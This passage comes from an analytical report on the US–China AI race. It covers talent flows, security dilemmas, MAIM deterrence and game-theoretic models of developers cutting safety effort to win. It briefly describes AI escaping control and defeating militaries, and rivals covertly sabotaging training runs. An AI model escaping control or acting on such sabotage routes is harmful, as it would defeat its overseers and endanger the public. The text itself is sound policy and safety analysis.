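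Outright theft is a separate problem. In 2024 federal prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. But Sheehan and Zhuang write that many of the best-known cases against Chinese researchers collapsed. Broad suspicion does harm even when it doesn't lead to a ban. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government.

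Suppose the United States had turned away all 100 of the researchers that Sheehan and Zhuang followed, and all of them had worked in China. China would have had 100 of them instead of ten. Even if the 87 who stayed in the United States had added nothing to American AI, turning everyone away would have been the better choice only if American training had made each returnee more than ten times as useful to China.

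The calculation leaves out any secrets that the 87 might pass on, and it treats researchers as equally valuable, although one researcher like Yang Zhilin may matter more than dozens of others. Still, a ban on Chinese researchers is hard to justify with these numbers. Restricting access to the most sensitive work makes more sense. A company can limit which employees see its weights and unreleased methods, whatever their nationality, which also protects it from Americans who might sell them. ARI similarly wants officials to vet Chinese scientists case by case instead of holding up whole groups of applications.

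### If AI does more of the research

When AI systems can do research, a country can add researchers by running more copies of a model, which takes compute. This amounts to a higher value of a in the earlier formula. The table shows how much more research than China the United States would do with seven times as much compute. The last column uses The Economist's projection that China could have twice as many top researchers by 2028.

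| Value of a | US advantage with today's ratio of researchers | US advantage if China has twice as many |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.6 times | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 2.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 0.9 | 5.7 times | 5.4 times |

No one knows the true value of a, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figures. If people do most of the research, China's growing pool of researchers could nearly cancel out the American advantage in chips, whereas the number of researchers hardly matters if AI does most of it.

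However, a few individuals could matter more than before. ARI suggests that AI may reduce the need for junior engineers while making rarer talent more valuable. Someone has to decide which questions automated researchers work on and whether to believe their answers. A person who directs thousands of them controls far more compute than a research scientist does today, and could take much more knowledge to a competitor.

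A student who starts a doctorate in 2027 will probably finish after 2031. If transformative AI arrives by 2028, as Anthropic forecasts, better schools and more student visas will come too late to affect who builds it first, and only keeping or hiring today's experts will help. If it takes 15 years, education could decide the outcome.

### The shortage of safety researchers

Safety research draws on the same small group of people. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worldwide worked full time on technical AI safety. Even if all of them lived in the United States, they would make up less than 0.3% of the American AI authors and inventors in Stanford HAI's data.

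Much AI safety work needs skills that companies also want for making models more capable. An engineer who can run large training experiments can use them to make a model more honest or better at writing code. When companies bid for such people, universities and government institutes, where researchers can most easily criticise the companies, are likely to lose them first.

AI companies have the money to hire many more safety researchers. Another 600 at $1 million a year each would cost $600 million, less than 0.1% of what the five largest American investors plan to spend in 2026. The main obstacle is that most of the people who could do the job well straight away already work on capabilities. A company that wanted a much larger safety team within a few months would have to move some of them to safety work, which would slow its other research.

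Concentration also helps safety in some ways. Safety researchers at frontier companies can study new models before anyone else, and their methods spread when they change jobs. If only a few hundred people know how to do the riskiest experiments, they may find it easier to agree on precautions than thousands of people in dozens of countries would. But they depend on their employers for pay and access to models, so they may be reluctant to object publicly. China's travel limits make agreement across the Pacific harder, because researchers who can't get permission to attend a conference miss the conversations about safety there.

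## How one country's build-up changes what its rival does

China's plans depend partly on what the United States does. If American companies double their compute or Washington tightens its export controls, Chinese leaders may respond by spending more, stealing more or, in an extreme case, attacking. An estimate of the future American lead that assumes China will not change its plans could therefore be badly wrong.

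### The security dilemma

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" for a situation in which a state tries to make itself safer but frightens its rivals, whose response leaves it less safe than before. Applied to AI, the process goes roughly like this:

1. American leaders don't know whether China will try to build transformative AI first, so they expand compute and restrict chip exports as insurance.
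2. Chinese leaders see more data centres, a ban on chips and public talk of military superiority. A bid for dominance would look much the same.
3. They pay for more Chinese chips and data centres, also as insurance.
4. American leaders see the Chinese expansion, conclude that they were right to worry, and expand further.

One country's build-up can lead its rival to build up too, even if neither wants to dominate the other. But some American advocates make it easy for a rival to see a threat. Amodei hoped in his essay that military superiority could lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that such statements give the Chinese and Russian governments clear reason to fear for their security.

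Chips are the best real example so far. Chan told Congress that the first Trump administration's restrictions on Huawei and on chipmaking machines, and the Biden administration's controls of 2022 and 2023, pushed China's chip programme "into high gear". Chinese manufacturers now reportedly aim to raise their output of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. MERICS's *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* reports that Beijing made "independent and controllable" AI a key objective in the face of American controls. However, by 2014 China had already set out to become a leading chipmaker, so the controls sped up an existing plan.

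How far a build-up goes depends on how strongly each country reacts. Suppose the United States adds 10 gigawatts of data centres, and each country then adds half a gigawatt for every gigawatt its rival adds. China adds 5, the United States another 2.5, China another 1.25, and so on, until the United States has added about 13 gigawatts and China about 7. If each country matched its rival in full, they would keep building until one of them ran out of money, chips or electricity.

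Countries react less strongly when they can see what their rivals are doing, because they don't have to prepare for the worst case. AI is only partly visible, since a satellite can photograph a gigawatt data centre but can't show what the models inside can do. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about which of them is ahead.

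It also helps if a leader can convince its rival that it won't abuse its power. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could credibly promise not to "trample" other countries (threaten their survival), even if AI made this easy. They identify two problems that make a public pledge weak evidence. Any money or reputation staked on it may matter little to a country that is about to become far more powerful, and the leaders who made it may change their minds or lose office. Stronger measures would make the promise hard to break, for example by building respect for other countries' sovereignty into the AI models, but some of these depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

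Partial reassurance can be enough, though. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50% chance that AI can give a country decisive power, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40% chance that the United States would then trample China. The overall risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 10%. If American restraint cut the 40% to 20%, the overall risk would fall to 5%, which might be low enough to prevent a war.

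A country also reacts less strongly to its rival's build-up if it can tolerate coming second. It has little reason to panic if it expects to get similar AI a year after its rival, but it may take almost any risk if it expects to be permanently at its rival's mercy. President Trump made second place sound worse to both countries when he told reporters in July 2026 that "whoever wins that race is probably going to win" (Asia Times, 2026).

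### Two races based on bad information

The United States began the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, in case Germany built one. Chemists in Berlin had split uranium in December 1938, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible. The US Army took charge of the work in 1942. That same year, Germany decided against an industrial effort to build a bomb, but the Americans didn't know that.

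Governments can easily find new purposes for a large programme once the rival that justified it drops out. In November 1944, an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near building an atomic bomb. By then the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left because he thought the reason for the work had gone, but nearly everyone else carried on. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans tested the first bomb in July, after spending about $2 billion. The United States was still at war with Japan, and some officials already hoped that the bomb would strengthen their position against the Soviet Union.

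The bomb then started another race. Stalin ordered a crash programme within two weeks of Hiroshima, and spies inside the Manhattan Project helped his scientists. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States, when American intelligence still thought 1953 was the most likely date.

In the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, the United States overestimated its rival's build-up. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. An American intelligence estimate in August 1958 concluded that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy attacked the government over the gap in his 1960 presidential campaign. But new spy satellites found very few missiles, and by September 1961 the official estimate was 10 to 25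 launchers, still above the true number of four.

Better information did not undo the build-up. Kennedy had already sped up the American missile programmes, and the United States later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for the Soviet Union's weakness. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States, and the American build-up had helped bring about the Soviet lead that Americans had wrongly feared in 1958.

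Governments could make either mistake about AI. Estimates of the American advantage in compute already differ widely, and satellite images can't show how capable an unreleased model is.

### Is China racing for transformative AI?

If China isn't trying to be first, the American build-up may be turning it into the rival that the build-up is meant to beat. Chan told Congress that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to improve many industries and services with AI. Official plans largely support him. The government's 2017 AI plan and the later AI+ programme both concentrate on using AI across the economy. Robots are a key target for a new $138 billion national venture capital fund. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, said in June 2026 that China's greatest advantage "was never about building the largest model" but lay in having more factories and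 more uses for AI.

Rendall and colleagues add that neither country yet shows the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that "US-associated actors" constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. They also warn that some of these people profit from the story, much as arms makers have profited from exaggerated threats.

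Beijing's decision to keep most of Nvidia's H200 chips out of the country also suggests that it isn't trying to reach AGI as soon as possible. If it were, it would probably have let Chinese companies import every H200 they could get.

But the heads of leading Chinese AI companies do talk about AGI. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, described AGI as a certainty and superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Like their American counterparts, these executives have customers and recruits to impress, but they also control much of China's AI compute.

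The Chinese government has not given up on leading in AI either. Its 2017 plan set the goal of world leadership by 2030. In July 2026 a commentary in Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, welcomed American "panic" over Chinese models and said the contest was moving to new fronts. Chan himself describes the chip programme as "Manhattan Project-like".

A secret state project is possible too, though probably not a very large one. China has so few advanced chips that the government would have to take many of them from companies such as Alibaba, and outsiders would probably notice.

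The evidence suggests that the Chinese state puts adoption and self-reliance first, while several Chinese companies want AGI. The state's priorities could change quickly, because adoption requires many of the same chips, data centres and engineers as a race to AGI. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that since 2017 Chinese policy has shifted between promoting growth and tightening control, depending on how China judges its technology and economy. If China came to believe that the United States was about to gain decisive power, it would have a strong reason to put growth first and race to AGI.

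### How talk of a race becomes evidence for one

*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) examines what people said about DeepSeek in the months after it released its R1 model in January 2025. The study compares US government documents, articles from the Chinese state media site Xinhuanet, and posts on Reddit and its rough Chinese counterpart, Zhihu. Liu and Widder looked for the dominant way each source described the same things, such as the Nvidia H800 chips DeepSeek used for training. Nvidia had weakened these chips so it could sell them to China under the export controls of the time.

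| Texts | What the chips mainly represented |
|---|---|
| US government | A chokepoint that leaks |
| Reddit | Nvidia's share price |
| Xinhuanet | A blockade that failed |
| Zhihu | China's continued dependence on Nvidia's software |

American officials took DeepSeek's success as a sign that US export controls had gaps and needed strengthening. Chinese state media took it as proof that the controls couldn't hold China back and as a reason for the country to rely on its own technology. Both conclusions support more government action. If DeepSeek had failed, American officials could have credited the controls and still asked for more controls.

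Liu and Widder conclude that claims about a race justify spending, restrictions and new institutions, which officials and companies later cite as proof of the race. They see the same pattern in data centres. Before DeepSeek released R1, investors and governments paid for huge data centres because they believed that better AI always needs more compute, and then treated the data centres as evidence for that belief. R1 performed well with much less compute than people assumed its American rivals had used, but American officials still argued for building faster.

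The study is good evidence that each government could fit the same event into the story it already told. It is weaker evidence that the story causes the spending, because American companies would build many of their data centres for paying customers even without a Chinese rival. A government's public statements may also differ from its real reasons. The story explains export controls better than data centres, since the controls have little purpose without a race.

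The ordinary users in the study were less interested in who was winning. Engineers on Zhihu cheered DeepSeek but pointed out that it depended on American software. On Reddit, many people cared more about Nvidia, which lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day.

### What a country may do if it expects to lose

A country that is behind can spend more or copy the leader, and China is doing both. If neither works and the trailing country believes its rival is about to gain decisive power, it has a reason to sabotage the rival's AI or attack its data centres before the AI is finished, because afterwards it might be powerless.

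Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for the leading country. If its security is poor, spies can take its AI methods and model weights, and it loses its lead. If its security is excellent, the follower loses its easiest way of catching up and has more reason to attack. The follower might hope that a limited attack, using hackers or conventional missiles, would not lead to nuclear war. They cite a war game about AI races in which the countries in second place regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

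Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful that a rival would go to war over AI. They argue that politicians who think of superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to start a war over it, and they find it hard to imagine either China or the United States attacking a nuclear power to stop what looks like ordinary commercial research. They think the danger would rise sharply if one country's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also note that the United States risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba.

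Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026 show that data centres can already be military targets. But Iran was at war and wasn't trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence, so the strikes are weak evidence of what China would do in peacetime. War may be more likely to start with a crisis over Taiwan, where TSMC is based, since the island is already a source of tension between the US and China.

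### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. It calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power avoids attacking because the other would retaliate. Under MAIM, a state doesn't try to gain sole control of superintelligence because it expects its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds.

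On this argument, a state with sole access to superintelligence might be able to overpower all its rivals. Those rivals can't rely on its promises, so they will want to stop it. They can do so because frontier AI needs enormous data centres that are hard to hide or protect. A rival could start by spying, then bribe insiders or use hackers to secretly ruin training runs. If that didn't work, it could openly attack the power supply or cooling and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centres.

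Hendrycks and colleagues think states will be tempted to do this anyway, so they want to make it more predictable. They recommend that governments discuss which projects they would find intolerable, agree on ways to inspect data centres, and build the largest ones far from cities. They oppose the Manhattan Project for AI that the U.S.-China Commission recommended, because rivals would probably attack it or start their own.

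Most of the objections concern whether states would know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress. DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials because its gains came largely from better methods, which are harder for spies to detect. A state might miss a real breakthrough or mistake a harmless expansion of cloud computing for a bid for superintelligence. A rival would also find it hard to tell whether a state was spying to check on its progress or to steal from it.

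Even good intelligence could produce many false alarms. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is close to superintelligence, and that a state's spies would raise an alarm 90% of the time if it were close and 10% of the time if it were not. The chance of a correct alarm is 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5%, and the chance of a false one is 0.95 × 0.1, or 9.5%. About two alarms in three would be false, so a state that attacked after every alarm would usually be attacking a rival that was not close to superintelligence.

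Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor information makes a race to superintelligence dangerous whether or not states adopt MAIM. That is true, and inspections would help. But under MAIM, states would also prepare the means of sabotage, which would make it easier to act on a false alarm.

Critics also say that the threshold for sabotage is too vague. Hendrycks and Khoja propose setting it at fully autonomous AI research, in which many AI systems design their successors without people. They add that a threat can work without an exact threshold. For example, the United States has suggested that it might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no one has tested how severe the attack would have to be.

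Their threshold may be hard to apply. AI systems' share of research is likely to grow gradually, so two governments could easily disagree about when the research has become "fully autonomous". Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks superintelligence could then follow within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most forecasts put the gap at months to years.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that better methods and training spread across many sites could eventually make huge data centres unnecessary, leaving no obvious target. If developers also learned to resist hacking and other covert sabotage, rivals could attack only with missiles, and a deterrent that relies on firing missiles at a nuclear power is very unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM has to work for only some years, until states can agree on something more reliable. Even now, destroying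 one data centre would do limited damage to a company that uses several. An attack on chip supplies would do more damage, but it would also hurt many other countries.

Researchers at RAND doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or a rival sabotages it, so a determined state might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would warn everyone else. These drawbacks would probably deter a cautious government, but not one that expected to lose everything by coming second.

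MAIM also conflicts with protecting AI from theft. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid making their projects so secure that rivals panic. Aschenbrenner's plan to lock down American companies would do the opposite. Some measures could serve both aims, such as guarding the weights closely while leaving the power supply exposed. But a company that kept out every spy would also prevent its rival from checking that it wasn't close to superintelligence.

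### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to. Advocates of a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. The two authors accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and find that a race would then be dangerous in three ways:

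- **War.** Rational rivals would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might attack it.
- **Loss of control.** AI that could defeat the Chinese armed forces could also defeat the American ones if it escaped control. A decisive advantage also requires very rapid progress, which leaves little time to learn how to control the AI.
- **Concentration of power.** The few people in charge of such a system could overpower the rest of their own country, including its elected government.

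The United States could avoid the danger of war if China didn't understand superintelligence, but then there would be little need to race it. America could also avoid the danger by keeping its project secret, but secrecy is unlikely because the project would need huge data centres. The danger would also be avoided if China thought it could win, but then the race would have to be so close that America had no time to spare for safety.

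This is why Katzke and Futerman call the situation a "trust dilemma", in which each country prefers to hold back as long as its rival does too. They illustrate this with scores. By their description, a country gets 10 if neither races, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each country does better by racing no matter what its rival does.

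If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better when *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%, so by these numbers a country can do better by holding back even if it thinks its rival will probably race.

The result depends heavily on the score for racing alone. If that score is *x*, the required chance is 1/(11 − *x*):

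| Value of racing alone | How likely the rival must be to hold back |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 10 | 100% |
| More than 10 | Racing is always better |

An advocate of racing would score winning much higher than 2, because they expect the winner to keep control of its AI and use its power well. A government that agreed would race regardless, or would demand strong evidence that its rival was holding back before it did the same. So the argument convinces only someone who thinks winning would be nearly as bad as a race between both countries.

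Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is rational. The United States thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. It regards both outcomes as equally disastrous, so it builds. But the example leaves out the risk of provoking a war. If building also carried an independent 15% risk of a disastrous war, the combined risk would be 1 − (0.90 × 0.85), or 23.5%, and holding back would be safer. Even without any risk of war, holding back would be safer if an agreement cut the chance of China building superintelligence from 20% to 5%.

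Such an agreement requires each country to be able to see whether the other is keeping to it. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this because they expect a superintelligence project to look different from ordinary commercial AI. That seemed more plausible in 2024 than it does now, because companies use the largest American data centres both to train frontier models and to serve customers. Inspectors could learn very little from the size of a building, so they would have to find out what the chips were doing.

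## Why a race rewards cutting safety: the basic model

A company or country that is afraid of coming second can finish sooner by cutting its safety effort, meaning the compute, staff and time it spends on making a model safe rather than more capable. The developer gets most of the benefit of finishing sooner, while everyone shares the danger from a less safe model. Formal models of this choice can show when a developer gains from cutting safety effort, but they can't be used to work out how likely a disaster is.

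*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model that most later work starts from. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner's AI gets built, so the losers' safety levels don't affect the danger.

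| Outcome | Value to a team |
|---|---|
| The team wins and its AI is safe | 1 |
| Another team wins and its AI is safe | 1 − *e* |
| The winner's AI causes a disaster | 0 |

The letter *e* stands for enmity, which measures how bad it is for a team if another team wins. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States has an enmity of 1 because it fears Chinese superintelligence as much as losing control of its own.

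Enmity depends on the stakes as well as on how hostile the rivals are. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) point out in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that even bitter enemies are unlikely to take great risks to finish a new fighter jet first, because coming second would do them little harm.

### How much safety the leader can afford

Suppose there are two teams, the leader's capability is higher by Δ, and both teams know this. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, because it has to make up the whole lead by being less careful. Winning this way is worth almost *s* − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore undercuts the leader whenever:

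*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* > Δ/*e*

The leader would lose the race if it chose more safety than Δ/*e*, and choosing less would only make its own AI more dangerous. So it chooses Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, which is the result Armstrong and colleagues give.

For example, suppose the leader's capability is 0.7, the follower's is 0.5 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose complete safety, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.8. That would be worth almost 0.8 to the follower, compared with 0.5 for letting the leader win, so it would cut its safety and overtake. The leader would then cut its own safety slightly to get back in front, and the two would keep cutting in turn until the leader's safety reached 0.4. At that point the follower would have to go below 0.2 to win, and winning would be worth no more to it than letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2).

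| Capability lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

A lead of 1 in this model leaves room for complete safety at any level of enmity. If complete safety took an extra 12 months, an eight-month American lead over China would count as 0.67, and at an enmity of 1 the leader would have room for two-thirds of complete safety. A company only one month ahead of an equally hostile competitor would have room for one-twelfth, however long its country's lead. No one knows how long complete safety would take, and two American companies probably have less to fear from each other than from China.

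### Why knowing more can be dangerous

In the full model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is high, the gap between teams is usually too large to close by cutting safety, so they have less reason to cut it. µ is high if chips and talent mostly decide who wins the AI race, and low if a team can jump ahead by skipping a few months of testing.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations, in which teams know no one's capabilities, only their own, or everyone's. With no information, each of *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*), so each team chooses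 that level of safety, or complete safety if µ/(*en*) is above 1.

Their formulas for the three situations give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1:

| Teams | µ | No team knows any capabilities | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
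| 5 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks when that capability is low. But a weak team wins only if every other team is weak too, which is unlikely when µ is high. When all teams know each other's capabilities, even a very capable leader cuts safety if it has a rival close behind, and close races are much more common than races in which every team is weak.

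This result depends on enmity. With two teams, µ = 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 42% if each team knows both teams' capabilities and 56% if each knows only its own. Knowing neither is still safest, but AI companies can't forget what they know about their own models. They also can't easily hide all their progress, since they publish test results and sell access to their models.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, partly because the best two are likely to be closer together. The average gap between them is µ/3 with two teams and µ/6 with five. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and µ is very high, because a larger field is more likely to include a team strong enough to win safely. In that case, at µ = 10 and an enmity of 1, the risk of disaster is 0.5% with five teams and 1.3% with two. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge,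 and building trust between them to reduce enmity.

### When the better team can lose

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins, even if it is barely ahead. That gives teams a very strong reason to cut safety in a close race. Emery-Xu and colleagues make the result uncertain. If *d* is the difference between two countries' scores, the one ahead wins with probability:

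1 / (1 + exp(−*md*))

The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. If *d* is 0.1, the country ahead has a 55% chance of winning when *m* is 2, 65% when it is 6 and 99% when it is 50. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the case where *m* is infinite.

A country gains less by cutting safety when luck matters more, so less decisive races are usually safer. Luck also affects whether knowing a rival's capability makes the race more dangerous. Countries that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while countries that learn they are close cut safety. The second effect is larger only in very decisive races. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and µ = 1.44, knowing the rival's capability makes the race more dangerous only when *m* is above 6. Even then the difference can be small. For the same example, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of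 about 49% whether or not the teams know each other's capabilities.

A race can become more or less decisive as research advances. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately when they would have a bomb. They later carried out the first test even though Edward Teller, a Manhattan Project physicist, had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

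For AI, *m* could be high or low. More compute has improved models fairly predictably, which suggests that *m* is high, but DeepSeek's success with R1 suggests that a team with fewer chips can still do surprisingly well.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also apply their model to two Cold War races. The "missile gap" is their example of a race in which each country knows only its own capability. In the space race, Sputnik made Soviet progress public, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. These cases fit the model, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, and they are clearer evidence of countries speeding up than of countries cutting safety.

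Two changes make the model more realistic. If the loser's technology can also cause a disaster, both countries take less care, because each one's precautions do less to reduce the total risk. This version fits AI well, since several companies run models close to the frontier at the same time. Emery-Xu and colleagues also let countries differ in how much they mind a disaster. They suggest that democracies may mind more than autocracies, but in their model a democracy takes less care against an autocracy than against another democracy. People who want democracies to win because they are more careful should therefore expect them to lose some of that care during the race.

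A more recent model, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), also makes the winner uncertain but lets governments choose only between a complete pause and racing with a 15% risk of catastrophe.

### When waiting makes the technology safer

In practice, developers can learn how to make a technology safer while they wait to use it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) includes this in a model of two countries that move through three levels of knowledge. In each period, each country can wait, use the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or use a weaker version it understands better. At the highest level, it can use the technology without any risk of disaster. Waiting therefore improves safety, but the rival may act first.

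In this model, making the technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one country starts ahead of the other. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a country uses it, both countries hold back at first, and if the follower catches up, they use only the weaker version. If the chance is below about 17%, they use the most powerful version at every stage. A safety improvement that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would make both countries much less careful, and the overall chance of disaster would rise. Further improvements would lower it, because the countries would already be using the most powerful version as soon as they could.

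Stafford and colleagues also find that a larger lead can be more dangerous than a tie. A follower that expects to lose if it waits may gamble on technology it doesn't understand. If it caught up, it could get the same performance from a version it understood better. The follower takes this gamble only when enmity is high and its technology is good enough to give it a real chance of winning. Otherwise it waits. An experiment with human players, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), also links unsafe choices to falling behind.

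China is a capable follower, so if its enmity is high, an American lead of several months could be more dangerous than a tie or a lead so long that China gave up. But Stafford and colleagues warn against using their results to justify helping one side or holding back the other. They think reducing enmity may work better, since higher enmity never makes the race safer in their model.

### What cheaper compute does to safety

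Countries that want to win the race try to give their companies more compute. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, examine how this affects safety. Each player in their model buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = *B* × (compute for performance)^β

safety = *A* × (compute for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

*A* and *B* measure how productive the player is. Safety means the odds that the player avoids causing a disaster, so a safety of 9 means odds of nine to one, or a 90% chance. The number θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If θ is 1, a 10% improvement in performance lowers safety by about 9%.

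A player that doubles both kinds of compute multiplies its safety by 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the player starts with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. Doubling its compute raises that chance to about 91.5% if θ is 0.5, but lowers it to about 88.3% if θ is 1.5. Cheaper compute makes a race between identical players safer if θ is below α/β and more dangerous if θ is above it. No one has measured θ for frontier AI, so it isn't clear whether the current boom in data centres makes safety easier or harder to achieve.

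Subsidising compute for only one player makes a disaster more likely if the subsidy is small, unless θ is low. A very large subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, because the other players can barely compete and the subsidised player can use its cheap compute for safety.

This is the best theoretical support for building far more compute than a rival, but it holds only if the advantage is overwhelming. The United States has several times as much compute as China, yet Chinese models are only about eight months behind, so China can still compete. Jensen and colleagues also assume that better performance helps a player only by making it more likely to win. AI companies earn money from better models even without a close rival, so they might spend much of any extra compute on performance.

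When performance makes safety much harder, a government subsidy to the more productive player is usually safer than one to its competitor, because it widens the gap between them. But if θ is high enough, giving no subsidy is safest.

Helping the more safety-conscious player can backfire too. Suppose only the winner can cause a disaster, and one player thinks safety is harder to achieve than the other does. Subsidising the more worried player is better only if the other is far too relaxed. When their views are closer, the subsidy may push the less worried player to cut safety. So an American government that thinks its companies are only somewhat more careful than Chinese ones can't assume that helping them makes the race safer. Jensen and colleagues tested these results on a computer with many values but did not prove them in general.

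### More companies, less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. In this model, if the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe once it arrives. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also finds that each company races harder when there are more companies.

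When enough firms are racing, they all continue even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. In an invented example with three equal firms, AGI has an 80% chance of earning the winner 10 and a 20% chance of causing a disaster that costs every firm 50. Even for the winner, AGI is worth 8 − 10 = −2 on average. But a firm that drops out while the other two continue still faces an average loss of 10 from the possible disaster. If it stays in, it also has a one-in-three chance of winning, which reduces its average loss to about 7.3. Each firm therefore stays in, although all three would be better off if nobody built AGI.

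This could explain why some company heads warn about AI and ask for regulation while spending billions to build it. Bueno de Mesquita says firms may support common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety (quoted in UChicago Harris, 2026). That is plausible, but a company might also want rules that keep out new competitors.

The number of firms also determines whether giving each of them more resources reduces the risk of catastrophe. More resources always bring AGI sooner. Below a critical number of firms, they also make a catastrophe less likely once AGI arrives, because each firm can put more into both safety and speed. Above that number, they make a catastrophe more likely. A government that wanted to use cheap compute to improve safety would therefore have to limit the number of competitors too. Merging the leading companies would do that, but it would leave even fewer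 people in control of AGI.

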